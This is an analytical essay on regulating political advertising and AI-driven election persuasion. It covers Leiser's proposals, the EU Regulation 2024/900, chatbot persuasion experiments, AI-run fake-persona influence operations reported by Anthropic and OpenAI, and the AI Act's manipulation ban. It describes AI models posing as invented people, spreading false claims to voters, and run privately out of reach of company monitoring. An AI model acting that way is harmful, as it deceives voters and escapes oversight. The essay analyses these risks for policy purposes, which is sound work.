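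Political marketing firms would disclose their clients and backers to the Commission and agree to a code it could enforce. Courts could order social media companies to close the accounts of firms that practised deceptive marketing, and a firm that concealed its role could face a fraud charge. In return, firms would receive some immunity from civil liability, although the article leaves its scope unclear. Leiser also wanted election law to cover party and issue campaigning outside the usual regulated periods.

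By 2019 he was proposing to give the main responsibility to Ofcom and the ASA instead. He observed that advertising regulators usually passed political complaints to the Electoral Commission, which was understandably reluctant to interfere with political speech. The new scheme has more power over platforms, and its archive would let the public see the advertisements themselves. But it largely leaves out fake accounts that publish without buying advertisements, which the earlier plan could cover.

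### Paid advertisements and unpaid posts

Leaving out unpaid posts matters a great deal. By Leiser's own figures, unpaid Russian posts on Facebook reached 126 million people, while advertisements reached 11.4 million. The two audiences probably overlapped, but even if everyone who saw an advertisement also saw a post, 114.6 million people saw only posts. A perfectly enforced ban on the advertisements would therefore have made no direct difference to about nine in ten of the people reached.

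The three levels make the problem worse, because Leiser wants the least interference with ordinary users, and a Russian operator posing as an American voter looks like one. The 2016 plan would have allowed courts to close such accounts, but it depended on firms that a British regulator could identify and bind to a code. Neither plan deals well with a foreign government that uses its own staff.

An archive of the advertisements a platform sells would also omit payments that bypass the platform, unless the law required influencers to declare them. According to press reports, a party-financed contract of this kind was behind part of Romania's TikTok campaign.

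The best reply is that a partial remedy can still close a gap. Reach measures only whether something was shown to a person. An advertiser can also choose who sees a message and when, which makes advertising useful in the last days of a close race, whereas an unpaid post depends on other people to spread it. Advertisements can also recruit followers for a page whose later posts cost nothing, so a check on advertising might reduce the unpaid audience too. Payments also leave a record that investigators can follow.

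This reply works best for domestic politics. Parties and campaign groups at home buy advertisements openly, have reputations and assets to lose, and cannot easily escape a British regulator. The scheme could plausibly make them answerable for what they tell small groups of voters. It does much less to defend against foreign propaganda, the subject of the international law Leiser set out to learn from.

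Some of Leiser's later suggestions would apply to unpaid posts too. In the Leiden interview, he argues that neither the law nor public campaigns got people to wear seat belts as well as the irritating noise a car makes until the driver buckles up. He wants research into which features of a platform's design would similarly slow people down before they share a false story. Such a prompt would apply to paid and unpaid content alike, without a ban on either. He is also more cautious about regulation in the interview than he was in 2019. He still sees a "glaring hole" in the rules on political advertising, but he says that human rights law makes political speech very challenging to regulate.

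### The EU's rules and the response of the platforms

The European Union has since passed a law that addresses many of the same issues, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Political advertisements, online and offline, must carry a clear label and state who paid for them, what they cost and whether the advertiser used targeting. According to the European Parliament, one rule took effect earlier, in time for the 2024 European elections. It bars companies from refusing a sponsor solely because of where in the EU the sponsor lives or is established.

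The Regulation also limits targeting. EUbusiness reports that advertisers may target people online only with data collected from those people, and only if they have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. Profiling may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. In the three months before an election or referendum, companies may not provide advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU.

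Several of these measures resemble Leiser's. The limits on profiling operate at his system level. The Commission must also set up a public repository of online political advertisements, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Van Drunen adds that researchers gain new data through such repositories and access requests. The main difference is that the EU relies on disclosure, consent and a ban on foreign sponsors, while Leiser would have a regulator license each advertiser and a code govern content.

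Leiser used subsidiarity to argue for national regulation, whereas *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is Union law, based on the Union's powers over data protection and the single market. In EU law, subsidiarity can favour the Union when states cannot solve a problem separately, and online advertising crosses borders easily.

Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online advertising, responded by planning to stop political advertising in the EU. The encyclopedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* cites press headlines that Google was stopping it and that Meta would halt it in October, when the Regulation took full effect. The entry also records complaints that the Regulation defines political advertising too broadly and that officials gave companies too little technical guidance.

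A withdrawal of this kind goes further than anything Leiser proposed. It stops honest advertisements on those platforms as well as deceptive ones, while unpaid posts continue. A well-known party can still rely on its followers and news coverage, but a new or obscure one loses a fairly cheap way to introduce itself. Much the same happened to the Pensioners Party in Norway, although there the state was responsible, not a company. The public repository will also hold fewer advertisements if the biggest platforms sell none.

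The definition also matters for campaign groups. According to the same entry, critics fear that the rules could discourage groups from discussing subjects such as abortion or domestic violence in connection with proposed legislation. Animal Defenders International made a similar complaint about British broadcasting law. But a definition that covered only parties and candidates would exempt the advertisements on divisive issues that Russian operators bought in 2016.

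Britain has left the EU, so it is outside the Regulation. Parliament addressed part of the problem in the Elections Act 2022, which since November 2023 has required paid online political advertisements to carry an imprint stating who is promoting them and on whose behalf. The duty applies all year and extends to some unpaid election material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners. The Act did not create a licence for political advertisers, a code for the content of their advertisements or a public archive.

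## Does the argument carry over to campaigns run with AI?

In the campaigns Leiser described in 2019, software profiled voters and tested and targeted the messages, but people wrote them. He mentions artificial intelligence as a tool platforms might use to scan uploads for disinformation. He does not discuss programs that write propaganda or argue with voters one at a time.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both. Their replies fit Leiser's description of propaganda as algorithmic output better than the advertisements of 2016 did, although a person still decides which side a chatbot should take.

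A private chatbot conversation is even harder for opponents to rebut than a dark post, because no two conversations are the same. Leiser's proposed archive would also help less. If an advertisement led voters to a chatbot, the archive would record the advertisement and the page it linked to, but not what the chatbot told each person.

### The small effects of earlier campaigns

Leiser's sources, such as the turnout experiment by Haenschen and Jennings, gave little reason to think that online campaigns changed many votes. He also cites research on the Brexit referendum which found that a very small number of bots produced a disproportionate share of the messages, but that finding doesn't show whether anyone believed them.

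In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of the posts those users could have seen. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian campaign, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study covered only Twitter, so the result does not extend to Facebook or the leak of stolen emails, but it shows that audience size can be a poor measure of influence.

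### The chatbot experiments

Conversation may be more persuasive than a post. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before three national elections. In the United States, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

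The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that these effects were about four times those measured for traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

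The chatbots had larger effects in other experiments. They shifted ratings by around ten points on average among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, Smithsonian Magazine reports. In Canada the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from referring to facts. The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. They probably had weaker opinions about the measure than most Americans had about Trump or Harris, which would have made them easier to persuade.

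*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger British project on what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

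The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The written message alone therefore moved people by about seven points, which suggests that most of the effect came from receiving a good argument, whether or not it was part of a conversation.

The experiments weaken Leiser's account of a campaign that succeeds by matching each message to a voter's psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's earlier answers, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.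 Neither result rules out using personal data to decide whom to contact.

Facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked better. An instruction to supply information and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Few people could check that many in nine minutes, so the number of claims may have acted as a mental shortcut of the kind Leiser described in 2016.

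When the researchers told that version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to explain its persuasiveness. In a separate test, when the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A rule against false statements might therefore improve the quality of an AI campaign's arguments without reducing its influence much.

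The researchers also showed that persuasion does not require the largest models. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and at each turn it picked from at least twelve replies drafted by the chatbot. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about six points to nine, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computers, where no AI company could monitor or stop it.

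### From an experiment to an election

A four-point shift on a 100-point preference scale does not mean that 4% of voters changed their vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers the same candidate. The effect also fades, and according to the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, about a third of the American effect remained after more than a month. In the British experiments, the share remaining for GPT-4o was between 36% and 42%. Part of the effect therefore lasts, but a campaign would lose most of it if the conversations took place well before polling day.

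The larger obstacle is getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. If a campaign persuades 100,000 people in an electorate of five million to have such a discussion, and one in 25 changes their vote as a result, it gains 4,000 votes, or 0.08% of the electorate. That could decide an extremely close race, but an opponent with its own chatbot might cancel part of the gain.

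Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. People who expect an argument may resist it, so a chatbot posing as a neighbour could do better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* offers some support for this. Its 2,144 American participants discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, and those who had first read that the model was biased against their party were harder to persuade. A covert campaign avoids such suspicion by hiding its source, but it must first get people to talk politics with an account they do not know.

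### Influence operations that already use AI

Some influence operations have used language models for more than writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator used Claude to manage more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the character's politics. The operator served several clients with different political aims. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but could not confirm that any government was involved.

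This campaign was CyberTurfing with more capable bots than those Leiser described in 2016, because its accounts could keep a consistent character over time. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic did not measure whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI reported a similar effort in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). An operation that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, so that one organisation's output looked like a lively discussion. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that the operations in the report had not generally gained more engagement by using AI.

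AI companies can see how an operator uses their models, but they know much less about what readers later think or do. They also report only the operations they catch, and a more careful operator might avoid detection by running an open model privately. These cases show that AI can do much of the work of astroturfing, but not that it has made astroturfing effective.

### Manipulation beneath the interface

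Leiser's work since 2023 offers two ways for the law to respond. One is to regulate the platforms on which campaigns run. In *Reimagining Digital Governance* (2023), Leiser saw the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, as a move away from self-regulation. The DSA relies on risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, fact-checkers and "trusted flaggers" (organisations whose reports of illegal content receive priority). It does not make platforms monitor everything users post. Trusted flaggers can do little about a covert campaign whose posts are legal, and fact-checkers cannot easily check private conversations.

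The other approach is to regulate manipulation itself, which Leiser has pursued in his research on deceptive design. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, sort manipulative designs by how easily an inspector can detect them. Visible patterns, such as a box already ticked, appear on the screen. "Darker" patterns take more investigation, such as an option to withdraw consent hidden behind many clicks. The "darkest" patterns are in the underlying code and algorithms.

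Google's location tracking is one of their examples of the last kind. Users switched tracking off, but Google's systems kept storing their locations. An inspector could not have discovered this from the settings screen. A political equivalent might be a recommendation system that detects that a user lingers on frightening stories about crime and supplies more of them before an election, while each post and button could look ordinary.

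Leiser and Santos examined around 118 decisions by data protection and consumer regulators and found few signs of enforcement against the darkest patterns. They accept that regulators may lack the means to find these patterns, or that the evidence may not exist. Leiser (2025), in *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law*, develops the same distinction between tricks on the surface and manipulation built into a system. The book is mainly about businesses that exploit their users, so applying it to political campaigns goes beyond its main subject.

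Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their "online interfaces" in a way that deceives or manipulates users. In *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (2024), Leiser argues that this ban doesn't cover anything beneath the surface of the interface. He compares it to a law that controls the colour of a house's walls but ignores its foundations.

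The gap may be narrower than the comparison suggests. The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps, and Leiser and Santos themselves think a court could stretch the rule to cover algorithms. The Act also has separate rules for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce risks to things like elections and public debate. Under these articles, a regulator can ask a platform to change how its service works, not just how it looks.

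For a covert AI campaign, the more serious limit of Article 25 is that it restricts only the platform's own design. An outside firm that runs 500 fake accounts has not designed the platform's interface or algorithms, so the article would not apply to the firm even if courts read "interface" as broadly as Leiser would like. Articles 34 and 35 could still require a large platform to look for such accounts, but they do not prohibit the campaign.

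### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act could apply directly to the firm because it covers those who use AI systems as well as those who make them. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain forms of manipulation and has applied since February 2025. Leiser analysed a leaked draft close to the text adopted as Regulation 2024/1689. One difference is that the draft required harm to be "likely", while the final text requires it to be "reasonably likely".

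Leiser breaks the ban into six conditions, all of which must be met. Suppose the firm's 500 accounts pose as local parents, and a language model uses them to send undecided voters messages falsely claiming that a candidate plans to close the nearest hospital.

The first condition, the sale, supply or use of an AI system, is easy to meet. The Act covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU receive the system's output. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service might try to rely on that exemption.

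The second condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The fake parents are plainly deceptive. The draft Leiser quotes joins the three kinds of technique with "or", so a lie that voters read and understand can qualify. He makes the condition seem harder to meet than it is when he writes that the manipulation must be subliminal, meaning that people cannot consciously perceive it.

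The technique must then have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and it must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The firm intends to change how people vote, which is a form of behaviour. A false story about a hospital that appears to come from another parent could well impair a voter's judgement. An openly labelled chatbot that gave accurate arguments probably wouldn't, even if it changed more votes.

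The fifth condition is that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove because ballots are secret and voters have many reasons for their choices. The chatbot experiments could detect an average effect because they had a control group, which a real campaign lacks. But they could not identify which individuals would have answered differently without the conversation.

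Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. Leiser concludes that political manipulation remains lawful "unless it culminates in harm", and complains that the Act does not define harm. A vote for a different candidate does not obviously harm the voter. Leiser and Santos note that significant harm might include damage to the democratic process. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, since it mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests in particular. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices likewise list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and add that wider harm to society may compound them.

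The hospital campaign would therefore probably fall outside the ban unless a court accepted harm to an election as sufficient. The ban would more easily cover a campaign that drove people to violence or frightened patients away from treatment. Campaigns designed to polarise people would be among the hardest to cover, because the harm is spread across society and may not follow from any particular decision.

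Leiser's recommendations would not fix this. He proposes that courts read Article 5(1)(a) as a ban on influence "at a subconscious level" that could cause physical or psychological harm. This reading lowers the required likelihood of harm, but it drops the express reference to deceptive techniques and does not clearly cover harm to democracy. He would define deception as a system's misrepresentation of its own functions or performance, which might cover a chatbot's pretending to be a parent but not its lie about the hospital. He would also define an informed decision as one made with a complete understanding of all relevant information and alternatives, a standard hardly any voter has ever met.

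Another of his proposals is more useful for politics. He wants the Act to address systems that gradually change people's preferences, as well as those that provoke an immediate decision. A network of fake friends could influence someone's opinions for years without asking them to vote a particular way. Lawmakers would still have to distinguish that from ordinary political argument, in which people also try to change what others want.

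Other parts of the AI Act fit election campaigns more closely. The Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment, but it does not ban them. It also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A regulator could enforce that rule without proving that anyone changed their vote or suffered harm. The rule would be most effective against parties and companies that operate openly. Someone running fake parents from abroad would ignore it, and investigators would have to identify that person before anyone could enforce it.
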